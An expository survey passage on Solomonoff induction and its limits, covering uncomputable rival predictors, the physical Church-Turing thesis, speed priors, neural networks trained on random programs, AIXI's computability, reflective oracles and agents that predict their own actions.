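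This doesn't contradict any proven result about M, which is guaranteed to assign high probability only to strings with short programs. The description of x defines the string but doesn't give a way to compute it. A reader raised this objection to Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. Dai replied that uncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us.

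However, nobody could read this x. M gives every string of n bits a probability of at least 2^-(n + c), so a string that improbable must have about log₂(3^^^3) bits, far more than the observable universe could hold. If the threshold were 2^-1000, x would be short enough to read, but M's loss on it would be only about 1,000 bits.

Dai also gave a version about domination. If we can define P in some formal language, then in a richer language that can express what is true in the first, we can define a distribution that P doesn't dominate. For each n, this distribution gives probability 1/3^n to the first string to which P gives less than 1/3^^^n, and it copies P, scaled down, on all other strings. This extends the result that no limit-computable predictor is best to predictors at every level of definability.

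In his 2005 post, he had already considered a prior based on the length of an object's description in set theory. This prior allows for halting oracles, but it gives zero probability to a device that decides every statement of set theory. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a formal language of this kind cannot define its own truth, so no description in the language specifies the device. Any stronger prior would still exclude some stronger device. This is a reason to doubt that a perfect prior exists, but it doesn't favour any particular rival to M.

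### Is physics computable?

The *physical Church-Turing thesis* is roughly the claim that no physical process goes beyond what a computer can calculate. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, distinguish it from the original thesis of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, which concerned what a human clerk can calculate by following rules. They describe modest, bold and super-bold physical versions, and say that nobody knows whether any of them is true. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* argues that the strong evidence for the original thesis isn't about physical systems, so physicists shouldn't use that thesis to rule out proposed laws.

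The main evidence for the physical thesis is that computers have simulated many kinds of physical systems. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) reports a suggestion to make the thesis an axiom of physics, much as the repeated failure to build perpetual motion machines led to the second law of thermodynamics. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, add that all observations come from discrete events, such as clicks in a detector, and that they know of no test or application of actual infinities in nature.

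Copeland and Shagrir list several possible counterexamples. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation can produce uncomputable behaviour from computable initial conditions. No one yet knows whether those conditions are physically possible. Itamar Pitowsky proposed machines that use general relativity to let an observer learn in finite time the result of a computation that runs forever elsewhere.

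Philosophers also disagree about whether this is an empirical question. According to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017), Copeland thinks only experiments can show which functions physical systems can compute. Konstantine Arkoudas calls this a category error, because a physical process computes something only under an interpretation, and interpretation isn't a concept of physics.

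Some failures of the thesis would give rival predictors no advantage over M. If quantum events are truly random, no program can calculate their outcomes, which contradicts the stronger versions of the thesis. But a fair coin is still a computable source, so M predicts it well.

Other failures would help only a little. Suppose a coin lands on 1 with an uncomputable probability θ, perhaps because θ depends on an uncomputable physical constant. A predictor that uses θ can gain an unlimited lead over M, but only very slowly. Laplace's rule of succession doesn't use θ, and its loss on n flips is at most log₂(n + 1) bits more than that of any predictor with a fixed probability. M dominates Laplace's rule, so after a million flips M is at most 20 bits plus a constant behind the predictor that uses θ.

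Schmidhuber described a universe in which a simple law governs everything except some noise, which seems random but is the halting sequence. M would predict this noise well. If the noise were instead the digits of Ω, Schmidhuber's predictor S would outperform M by a much larger margin.

Schmidhuber acknowledged that such a pattern might be undetectable even in principle, and so might interest philosophers more than practical people. He thought it more plausible that a short, fast program generates the apparent noise in our universe, and he predicted undiscovered regularities in events such as neutron decay. If he is right, the source is computable and no rival predictor can gain an unlimited lead over Solomonoff induction.

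An uncomputable process might also be impossible to exploit. *Hypercomputation* considers the possibility that machines more powerful than any computer exist but nobody can understand them well enough to use them to compute a chosen function. A forecaster likewise needs to know something about which uncomputable sequence or probabilities the process produces in order to beat M.

### What finite data can show

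Every finite set of observations has a computable explanation, because a program can list them. Shapiro (2000) concludes in *physical computability* that no amount of data could verify that a machine solves the halting problem. *The Myth of Hypercomputation* traces essentially the same argument to the logician Dana Scott.

Finite data can't conclusively verify even ordinary physical laws, so Leshem (2006), in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, used a weaker standard. After each new bit from a device, a test accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the device is printing a particular sequence z. The test may change its verdict finitely many times, as long as it is correct from some point on. If z is computable, a test can meet this standard by comparing each bit with the corresponding bit of z. Leshem proved that no computable test meets it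 if z is not computable.

To see why, suppose such a test exists. When the device prints z, the test accepts after every bit from some point m onwards. The test must eventually reject any other sequence, so only z has this property. We can therefore compute any bit of z by listing longer and longer strings and discarding those that the test rejects at any point after m. Eventually, all the remaining strings agree on the bit we want. So z would be computable, which is a contradiction.

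Testing is easier if the device gives more than a yes or no. Suppose that, for each program, it must output either the number of steps after which the program halts or "never halts". We can check a number by running the program for that many steps. If "never halts" is wrong, we will find out when the program halts. Every error can therefore be found in finite time, so an observer who trusts the device until finding an error is right about it from some point on.

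This doesn't contradict Leshem's theorem, because the method works only if every answer ends. If the device prints its answers in bits, it could start to print a number and never finish, and the observer would never know.

The checks can also take far too long. Leitsch and colleagues prove that no computable function of a problem's length bounds the length of the proofs needed to check such answers. They suggest testing the device on problems people have already solved. If it answers them all correctly, and takes no longer on those with long proofs, this would at least indicate that it works differently from any computable proof system.

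A forecaster who gives positive weight to the hypothesis that an oracle is genuine can come to believe it. If that weight is 2^-100 and the oracle's answers are the digits of Ω, the hypothesis overtakes M once M's total loss exceeds 100 bits.

However, although a program can verify upper bounds on M's loss on particular data, any reliable system of axioms can prove lower bounds only up to some number of bits. The argument is like Gregory Chaitin's for Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the system could prove, for every number L, that M's loss on some string exceeds L bits. A program could search for the first such proof and print the string. The program would need only about 2 log₂ L bits to specify L, plus a constant, so M's loss on the string could not be much more than that. For large L, this contradicts the proof. An observer could therefore have good reason to believe that a rival is a million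 bits ahead of M, but the lead that the observer can prove is limited by the axioms used.

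## What is left of these advantages when a predictor must answer in finite time?

A forecaster has to state a probability before the next bit arrives, so anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor must stop the approximation and use the current guess. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor. Its lead over M is bounded, so a rival to M loses its unlimited advantage. An approximation of M that stops this way also loses M's guarantee against all computable predictors.

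### When to stop the approximation

Sterkenburg presents the choice of a stopping rule as a dilemma. If a program can follow the rule, the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor. An example is a forecaster that runs every program of up to n bits for 2^n steps before predicting bit n. For any such predictor, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which it loses about one bit at every step. If no program can follow the rule, a forecaster has no effective way to follow it either, and Sterkenburg argues that we can then no longer call M within reach on the grounds that programs can approximate it.

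The dilemma also applies to the predictors that beat M. An equal mixture of M and a predictor that assigns probability 1 to each correct digit of Ω loses at most 1 bit on those digits. If the mixture has to stop computing and answer, it can use only the digits of the running total so far, many of which will still change. The stopped mixture is computable, so M's loss exceeds its loss by at most a constant. M loses at least n bits, minus a constant, on the first n digits of Ω, so the stopped mixture does too. A logical inductor loses its lead in the same way if it has to predict bit n using the prices on day n.

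On a finite amount of data, the dilemma is less severe. After some fixed number of steps, the approximation stays within 0.001 of M's predictions on every string of up to a million bits. A program that contained this number would be as good as M for most purposes. But there is no general method for computing such a number from the length, because it would let us compute M's predictions to within 0.001 for every string, which Putnam's argument rules out.

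### Why two approximations may never agree

M depends on the choice of universal machine, and no program can compute it. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the usual replies to these two objections are incompatible.

The reply to the first objection is that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. If the data come from a computable source, every version of M converges to the true probabilities with probability 1, so any two versions end up agreeing. Neth bases a more general claim on a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, who proved that if two probability measures give positive probability to exactly the same events, each gives probability 1 to their predictions converging. Neth argues that versions of M meet this condition because they dominate one another.

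The reply to the second objection is to use a computable approximation. Neth requires the approximation to be a computable probability measure, since the forecaster has to calculate its predictions and they should obey the laws of probability. But every such measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, which Neth builds with Putnam's construction. Another computable measure may give this sequence positive probability, and then the theorem doesn't apply to the two measures.

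In Neth's example, the first measure treats the bits as fair coin flips. His version of the construction picks 0 when 0 and 1 are equally likely, so it produces an endless run of zeros. Suppose the second measure gives equal prior weight to a fair coin and to a sequence of only zeros. After ten zeros, the probability that the next bit is 0 is 1/2 under the first measure and 0.9995 under the second. The gap is wider for the probability that all the remaining bits are zeros, which is zero under the first measure and 0.999 under the second. Neth cites a result of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises the example. If one measure gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under the other, then the first also gives positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as the data accumulate.

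We could allow only approximations that give positive probability to the same events. Neth objects that these would all rule out the same computable sequences, but M was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability.

A referee suggested another solution: a person's real prior could be M, and the computable approximation could just be a tool for calculating and reporting it. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem, but he doubts that people or machines can have a prior they cannot compute. Even if they could, their log loss wouldn't improve, because it depends only on the probabilities they report.

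Sterkenburg agrees with Neth and adds that the advice to approximate M rules out almost nothing. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within chosen limits on time and program length. The predictor then counts as an approximation of that machine's M.

Neth's argument shows that lasting disagreement is possible, but not that it is likely. If two approximations are mixtures that both include the true source, both converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Two mixtures can therefore disagree forever only if at least one leaves out the true source or the data are atypical of it.

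### How a specialised predictor can stay ahead of M

Even a forecaster with unlimited computing power might do worse with M than with a simple program. M's loss can exceed that of a component with weight 2^-1000 by up to 1,000 bits, and the data may end before M predicts as well as that component.

Suppose the data repeat a block of 1,000 coin flips. A predictor that stores the block loses nothing and needs almost no computing time. M has to learn the block from the data. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than 1,000 bits prints the block, so M loses about 1,000 bits the first time through and very little after that. Over a million bits of data, this averages only about 0.001 bits per step, but if the data end after the first 1,000 bits, M has done no better than guessing at random.

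The specialised predictor wins because it has information that M lacks. If M's earlier data included the block, most of the advantage would disappear.

M can also start badly because of the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a universal machine with no programs of m bits or fewer, where m can be any number. The usual guarantee limits M's errors on a deterministic sequence to about the length of the sequence's shortest program. With this machine, that limit is never below m.

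A weaker guarantee doesn't always mean worse predictions. Suppose a machine is modified to ignore its first m input bits. Each program becomes m bits longer, but 2^m programs now produce the same output as each old one. The total probability of every string is therefore unchanged, and so are M's predictions.

Another result of Leike and Hutter shows how to make the predictions themselves worse. If we multiply any universal mixture by 2^-1000 and give the remaining weight to any computable measure, the result is still a universal mixture, so it is the M of some universal machine, apart from its value at the empty string. If the added measure is a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.49, and the data are all ones, this version of M predicts 0 for at least the first 960 steps, because the coin's predictions are only slightly worse than chance and its weight falls slowly. If we replace 2^-1000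 with 2^-1,000,000, M makes more than 960,000 wrong predictions on one of the simplest possible sequences.

The same method can improve M. If we give half the weight to a predictor we trust, M's loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than 1 bit. But then we have chosen the machine to suit our expectations about the data. Sterkenburg thinks that arguments for a particular machine amount to arguments for particular assumptions. Since every computable method must make restrictive assumptions, he recommends examining them directly instead of approximating a universal method.

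### Speed priors

M gives a program the same weight whether it takes a second or a billion years to print the data. A *speed prior* gives less weight to slow programs, and this makes it computable. Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it and introduced a variant, which we can call V:

V(x) = Σ 2^-|p| / t(p, x).

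Here t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x, and the sum runs over the same programs as in the definition of M. A ten-bit program that takes 1,024 steps to print x contributes 2^-10 to M(x) but only 2^-20 to V(x). Strings that no program can print within a million steps have total probability at most one in a million under V.

Schmidhuber's version comes from a search procedure that runs in phases. Phase i runs every program of up to i bits, and each extra bit of length halves the time a program gets. Up to a constant factor, the resulting prior replaces 2^-|p| in the formula for V with 2^-2|p|. The program in the example contributes about 2^-30.

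V's regret is no longer bounded by a constant, but it grows slowly. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. Its contribution to V is 2^-100/n², so V's total log loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. After a million bits, this bound is about 140 bits, compared with 100 for M.

Filan and colleagues also proved an error bound for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time. The bound has the same form as Hutter's for M. If a guesser who knows the source expects to make E errors in n steps, a guesser who uses V expects to make at most 2D + 2√(ED) more, where D grows at most logarithmically with n.

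The proof doesn't work for Schmidhuber's version. A typical string of n fair coin flips has no program much shorter than n bits, and his prior counts this length twice. The resulting bound on regret grows in proportion to n, which is too weak to be useful.

Both priors take a long time to compute, even to within a fixed percentage:

| | V | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Learns deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time | Yes | Yes |
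| Learns random sources with probabilities that a program can estimate in polynomial time | Yes | Unknown, but Filan and colleagues suspect not |
| Known upper bound on computing time for any string | Doubly exponential | Exponential |
| Known upper bound when a polynomial-time program prints the sequence | Exponential | Polynomial |

Doubly exponential time grows roughly like 2^(2^n). For a string of ten bits, this is already a number with 309 digits.

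No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time for all strings. If one could compute V that fast, Putnam's construction would give a polynomial-time sequence on which V's guess is wrong at every step. This is impossible because V makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any polynomial-time sequence.

Vladimir Vovk found a faster alternative to V in 1989, and Filan and colleagues compare the two. If we fix limits in advance on how complex the source is and how long its probabilities take to compute, a polynomial-time predictor can learn every source within those limits. It has no guarantee for sources whose computation time needs a larger polynomial, whereas V covers all polynomials.

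### Time limits backed by proofs

Another way to get a computable predictor is to give up on programs that take too long. It is hard to set a time limit that slow but correct programs will eventually meet. In *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, Zimmermann and Cremers set the limit using an axiom system, such as Peano arithmetic.

After seeing n bits, their learner lists the first n theorems of the system and picks out any that state that a certain program halts on every input. It runs each of those programs on input n and takes the largest output as its time limit. Every run finishes if the theorems are true.

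The learner then runs each program of up to n bits until the program has printed n bits or reached the limit. It permanently discards any program that prints a wrong bit and suspends any that reaches the limit. A suspended program can return when the limit is higher, but each return halves its weight. The learner predicts the next bit from the remaining programs, giving shorter ones more weight.

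Zimmermann and Cremers proved that the learner succeeds on a sequence if some program prints it within a time bound that can be proved from the axioms to be computable for every n. The learner succeeds when the probability it assigns to all the remaining bits together converges to 1.

Stronger axioms therefore let the learner predict more sequences. RCA₀, a weak system logicians use to compare the strength of theorems, can prove that a function is computable on every input exactly when it is *primitive recursive*. Such functions include 2^n and a tower of n exponents. Peano arithmetic can also prove this for the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any primitive recursive function, but not for the Goodstein function, which grows faster still.

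No reliable axiom system covers every computable sequence. The learner is computable, so Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that it fails to learn. By the theorem, the axioms cannot prove a time bound for any program that prints this sequence.

This limitation may have little practical importance, since a source that needs more time than a tower of exponents would produce very little data. Zimmermann and Cremers consider sources that run alongside the learner and take at most some fixed multiple of n steps to produce n bits. A time limit of n² is eventually enough for any such source, so even the learner based on RCA₀ succeeds. Putnam's construction still produces a sequence that this learner fails to predict, but no source of this kind could compute that sequence fast enough.

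They conclude that Solomonoff induction is incomputable because the learner has no information about how long the source has been computing the next bit. They suggest adding clock signals to the data, with 00 for a tick and 10 or 11 for an ordinary bit. Every computable source would then produce data at a steady rate, but the learner would also have to predict the ticks. If a source takes a billion steps to compute one bit, the learner first receives a billion ticks, and the theorem doesn't limit how many errors it makes before it succeeds. The theorem covers only deterministic sources.

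### Neural networks trained on random programs

We can use random programs to choose a predictor in advance, instead of weighing programs during prediction. One version of bounded Solomonoff induction runs random programs for a limited time to create practice problems. It tests j candidate predictors on j² problems each and uses the one with the lowest average squared error. As j grows, the method does about as well as any polynomial-time predictor on average over such problems. This does not guarantee good predictions on any particular sequence.

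In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained neural networks, using log loss, to predict the output of random programs run on a simple universal machine. The best possible predictor for such data is the distribution that generates them, a bounded version of M. If the data were unlimited, the bounds were loosened and the network could represent and learn the result, its predictions would converge to those of normalised M.

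Their programming language had seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps, used 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They compared five types of network, each in three sizes. These included Transformers, the type used in large language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a memory. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. The networks were small, with six layers in the largest Transformer.

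Some tests had a known best answer. In one, the probability of each bit depended on up to 24 preceding bits, and an exact Bayesian mixture gave the best possible predictions. The largest Transformer matched the mixture, and the largest LSTM nearly did. In another, the networks learned 15 tasks such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers, and the largest Transformer did best.

On the output of random programs, larger networks generally did better, and all of them had losses below an upper bound on Solomonoff's loss. They may still have done worse than M, because the bound counts only one program for each sequence, a shortened version of the one that generated it. At about 2.8 bits per instruction, a 20-instruction program gives a bound of 56 bits. M sums the contributions of all programs that print the sequence, so its true loss may be much lower, and Grau-Moya and colleagues describe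 their bound as rather loose.

The data in this test came from a bounded version of M, so no network could have beaten the ideal except by luck. The experiment can therefore measure only how closely a network approximates bounded M.

It is also a limited test of universality, because most random programs do something simple. Only about 0.02% produced an output without an obvious regularity. Grau-Moya and colleagues later found a way to sample programs that raised this share to 2.5%, but they had not yet retrained the networks on the new data. They proved that changing how programs are sampled keeps the method universal under mild conditions, since the new distribution is the M of another universal machine.

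What the networks learned carried over to other data. Transformers trained only on random programs were slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, and LSTMs benefited most on the data with a known best predictor. M's guarantee holds at every length, but the Transformers did badly on sequences longer than those in training. They were trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and when they were tested on 1,024, their predictions deteriorated rapidly after the 256th. The LSTMs performed best on the longer sequences.

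On other data, a trained network could beat M for as long as anyone uses the network. A network with a million 32-bit parameters may take up to 32 million bits to describe, so M's regret bound allows the network a lead of about that many bits. A sequence of 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17 contains only about 1,050 bits, which is far too few to tell from the bound which predictor would do better.

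More recent work has looked for a similar preference for simplicity in untrained networks. Sterkenburg describes an experiment, published in 2025, in which Mingard and colleagues gave a network random parameters and recorded which function it computed from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured with a standard compression algorithm. They considered this qualitatively similar to Solomonoff induction.

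Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but doubts that the comparison with Solomonoff helps explain it. Every predictor assigns higher probability to sequences that are simple by some standard, since we can always define a code that gives short descriptions to the sequences it rates as likely. A network's bias towards functions that one algorithm compresses well is an assumption about the data, and he thinks researchers should ask which data it suits.

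## What do better predictors imply for AIXI and other idealised agents?

AIXI is an idealised agent that uses a version of M to predict the results of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a formal description of general intelligence. Replacing M with a predictor that has lower log loss strengthens AIXI's guarantees only in incomputable environments. The change doesn't make AIXI explore or let two AIXIs model each other. Later work solved mutual modelling by using a different class of environments.

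### How AIXI chooses actions

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An *environment* gives a probability for each percept, given the current action and all earlier actions and percepts. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Later rewards count for less, which keeps the discounted total finite.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it uses a weighted mixture ξ of all lower semicomputable environments, including semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than 1. This mixture is the counterpart of M for an agent whose actions affect the data. AIXI calculates the expected total reward of every plan under ξ, including plans whose later actions depend on later percepts, and takes the first action of the best plan.

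AIXI's ability to learn depends on M. If the true environment is computable, the predictions of the mixture ξ converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities for the actions AIXI actually takes. This requires only that ξ assign the true environment a positive weight, so a mixture of just the computable environments would also work.

An agent with a stronger mixture can earn more reward in some incomputable environments. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for each digit of Ω that the agent guesses correctly, and each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. This environment is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable, so AIXI's mixture doesn't contain it. We can add it with a weight of 0.9 and scale the other weights down to a total of 0.1. Guessing every digit correctly is then worth at least 0.9 of the maximum, while a plan that starts with a wrong guess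 is worth at most 0.55. The new environment's predictions are always right, so its weight never falls below 0.9. The same comparison therefore holds at every step, and the agent guesses every digit correctly.

AIXI has no such guarantee. But the new agent succeeds only because we gave it Ω, and no limit-computable mixture covers every environment of this kind.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

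Suppose an agent has two buttons and gives almost all its weight to two environments. In both, the left button yields a reward of 0.2 at every step. In the good environment, the right button always yields 1. In the bad one, pressing it once ends all rewards forever. If the bad environment has weight 0.9, pressing the right button is worth about 0.1 per step, so the agent presses the left one.

The two environments make the same predictions about the left button, so their weights never change. If the good environment is the true one, the agent predicts every percept correctly but earns only a fifth of the reward it could. Its log loss stays close to zero, so a better predictor would hardly lower it.

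Leike showed that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically in this way. He also examined *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, but so is every other policy, even always pressing the same button, because for any two policies that act differently, some environment rewards only the first one's choice.

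Some agents avoid the problem by exploring more than the expected reward justifies. Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable one that is *weakly asymptotically optimal*, meaning the average gap between its value and the best achievable value goes to zero.

### Is lost probability a chance of death?

AIXI's environments can lose probability, so the definition of expected reward has to specify what happens when an environment produces no further percept. A common interpretation is that the agent dies and receives no more rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* develops an alternative in which the agent doesn't know what comes next. Any continuation is possible, and the agent values its plan by the worst one. This calculation is called a *Choquet integral*.

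The paper's example has two actions. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the environment ends before paying. The first reward counts 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on the interpretation:

- If the end of the environment is death, the value is 2/3.
- If the agent assumes the worst continuation, the value is 4/3, because every reward in this example is at least 1.
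- If we normalise the environment, action 2 pays 2 every time and the value is 2.

Only the death interpretation favours action 1 here. But Wyeth and Hutter proved that the death and worst-case interpretations agree whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, since the worst continuation then gives zero reward. They differ again if rewards can be negative. For example, an agent with only negative rewards would prefer death under the death interpretation, but under the worst-case rule it gains nothing when the environment ends.

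The worst-case rule also works for goals other than rewards, as long as the utility function is *continuous*. Roughly, this means that events in the distant future make little difference. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses. Pressing one step later always earns more, so no policy is best.

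If the utility function is also lower semicomputable and never negative, so is the value of the best policy. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to match a real chance of death. But they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and they see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability.

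A mixture of proper measures makes all three calculations agree, because no probability is missing. However, we then make the arbitrary choice when constructing the mixture. In the limit-computable mixture C, repaired programs favour the earliest strings in dictionary order. If a string of zeros encodes the lowest reward, a repaired program predicts the lowest reward from then on, which resembles death. If zeros instead encode the highest reward, the same program predicts the highest reward.

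### Why planning is harder than prediction

M's predictions are limit-computable, but AIXI as Hutter originally defined it is not, at least for some universal machines. Leike and Hutter identified two causes in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015).

One problem is that when two actions have equal values, a program's estimates of those values may overtake each other forever, so the program never settles on an action. The agent can avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small ε of the best. A program can then keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is ahead by more than ε/2. Since the estimates converge and there are finitely many actions, the program changes its choice only finitely often.

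The other cause is that the original definition counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever. The original AIXI assigns the first action a value of zero and chooses the second. It is also hard to compute which histories count, because no finite computation can confirm that an environment will never end. Counting every reward the agent receives fixes both problems.

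Leike and Hutter's upper bounds for agents with an infinite future are as follows.

| | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, a computable measure | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward received | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, counting only rewards in endless histories | Limit-computable with a stronger oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |

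The first row shows that planning adds difficulty even when there is nothing to learn. The agent can ignore the distant future. For example, if each reward counts half as much as the one before, everything after the tenth step is worth less than 0.1% of the total. But the agent still can't always tell whether two actions are equally good. Leike and Hutter's lower bounds don't settle whether the exactly optimal agent in the second row could be limit-computable.

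If ξ were a limit-computable measure, its environments would never end, so the last two rows would be the same and a near-optimal agent would be limit-computable under either definition. Switching to a proper measure therefore removes one of the two causes, but the other, ties, remains.

No version of AIXI is computable, and the proof resembles Putnam's. Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. A computable environment could run that program and give no reward as long as the agent's actions matched its output, then give a reward of 1 at every step after the first departure. AIXI would never depart, so it would receive no reward, and its expected reward from staying would fall toward zero. But this environment would keep at least its initial weight w in the mixture, since its predictions would all be correct, so AIXI would value departing at w or more. Once its expected reward from staying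 fell below w, AIXI would have to depart, contradicting the assumption that the program computes its policy.

### Why two AIXIs cannot model each other

When two AIXIs interact, each is part of the other's environment. AIXI's mixture contains only lower semicomputable environments, and an environment that includes another AIXI is not lower semicomputable. Each agent therefore gives its actual environment zero weight, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

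Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives the others' actual strategies positive probability. Their play then approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

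*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in a small class cooperates until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any belief about these strategies is also in the class. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

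Adding the missing strategy doesn't necessarily help, because it changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses. A stronger mixture has the same problem. We could add an environment that contains AIXI, but an agent using the new mixture would no longer be AIXI.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, 2015) avoids this loop by introducing the oracles that Kusum's universal predictor uses. These oracles answer questions of the form "does this machine output 1 with probability greater than p?"

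This could create a paradox, because a machine could query the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow any answer when the probability exactly equals the threshold p.

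The rules also don't fully determine the oracle's answers when a machine might not halt. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. It can switch from yes to no anywhere between these values. If it switches at 0.4, this in effect divides the 0.2 probability of running forever equally between the two outputs.

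Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. At stage k, their algorithm considers tables that answer the first k questions to a precision of 2^-k. It runs the machines for k steps and discards any table that contradicts the results. Each stage has finitely many tables, and because a reflective oracle exists, some chain of ever larger tables is never discarded. The algorithm follows one chain until it fails and then tries the next, so its answer to each question eventually stops changing.

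A reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a machine could use it to compute the answers of the limit-computable reflective oracle, including the answer about its own output. The machine could then deterministically output the opposite, which is impossible.

The policies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle include all the computable ones, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the whole class. Ties are no longer an obstacle. To compare two actions, the agent considers a machine that outputs 1 with probability

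½(1 + value of the first action − value of the second).

If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, for example, this probability is 0.6. The agent queries the oracle about whether the probability exceeds 1/2 and takes the first action if the answer is yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, but both actions are equally good.

### What the agents learn to do

Leike and colleagues applied their result to agents that don't know what game they are playing. Agents that maximise expected reward may explore too little, so the researchers considered agents that use *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for it for a while, and then picks again. For every ε above 0, these agents converge in any computable game to policies from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating.

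In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which they say the 2016 paper had not correctly solved. They constructed a policy that belongs to the reflective-oracle class and dominates every policy in it. If each player in a known, computable, repeated game uses this policy as their belief about each opponent and plays a best response, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium without artificial exploration. Wyeth and colleagues also proved that all their results hold with limit-computable strategies.

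In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose at random. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that rational players could not learn this. They reasoned that if the payoffs are changed by small random amounts, exact ties between the two actions have probability zero, so rational players would never randomise and could not learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also make the two actions' values exactly equal, because it is free to choose how to divide missing probability.

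All the players must use the same reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. They suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its own actions as choices made from outside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict both their percepts and their actions. These agents' hypotheses are *universes*, which include the agent itself.

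Predicting its own actions can change what an agent does. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In standard game theory, defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. But an agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence about the copy's choice, so it expects that if it cooperates, the copy will too. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a Solomonoff-style prior always leads an agent to expect some connection between its own policy and its environment. One reason is that a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents.

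Meulemans and colleagues needed a class of universes that includes these agents. Reflective oracles provide one, but they object that the oracle can assign missing probability without regard to simplicity. They proposed a *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture of machines that can query the mixture's own predictions. Like M, it leaves the missing probability unassigned. They proved that every suitable prior has at least one such inductor, and it may have more than one.

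The inductor requires all agents to share the same prior. It also requires a machine to fix a limit on its number of questions before it produces each bit, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future. Agents that use the inductor can still plan further and further ahead with ever smaller errors. Meulemans and colleagues proved that these agents converge to approximate *subjective equilibria*, in which each agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because agents may have wrong beliefs about actions nobody takes.

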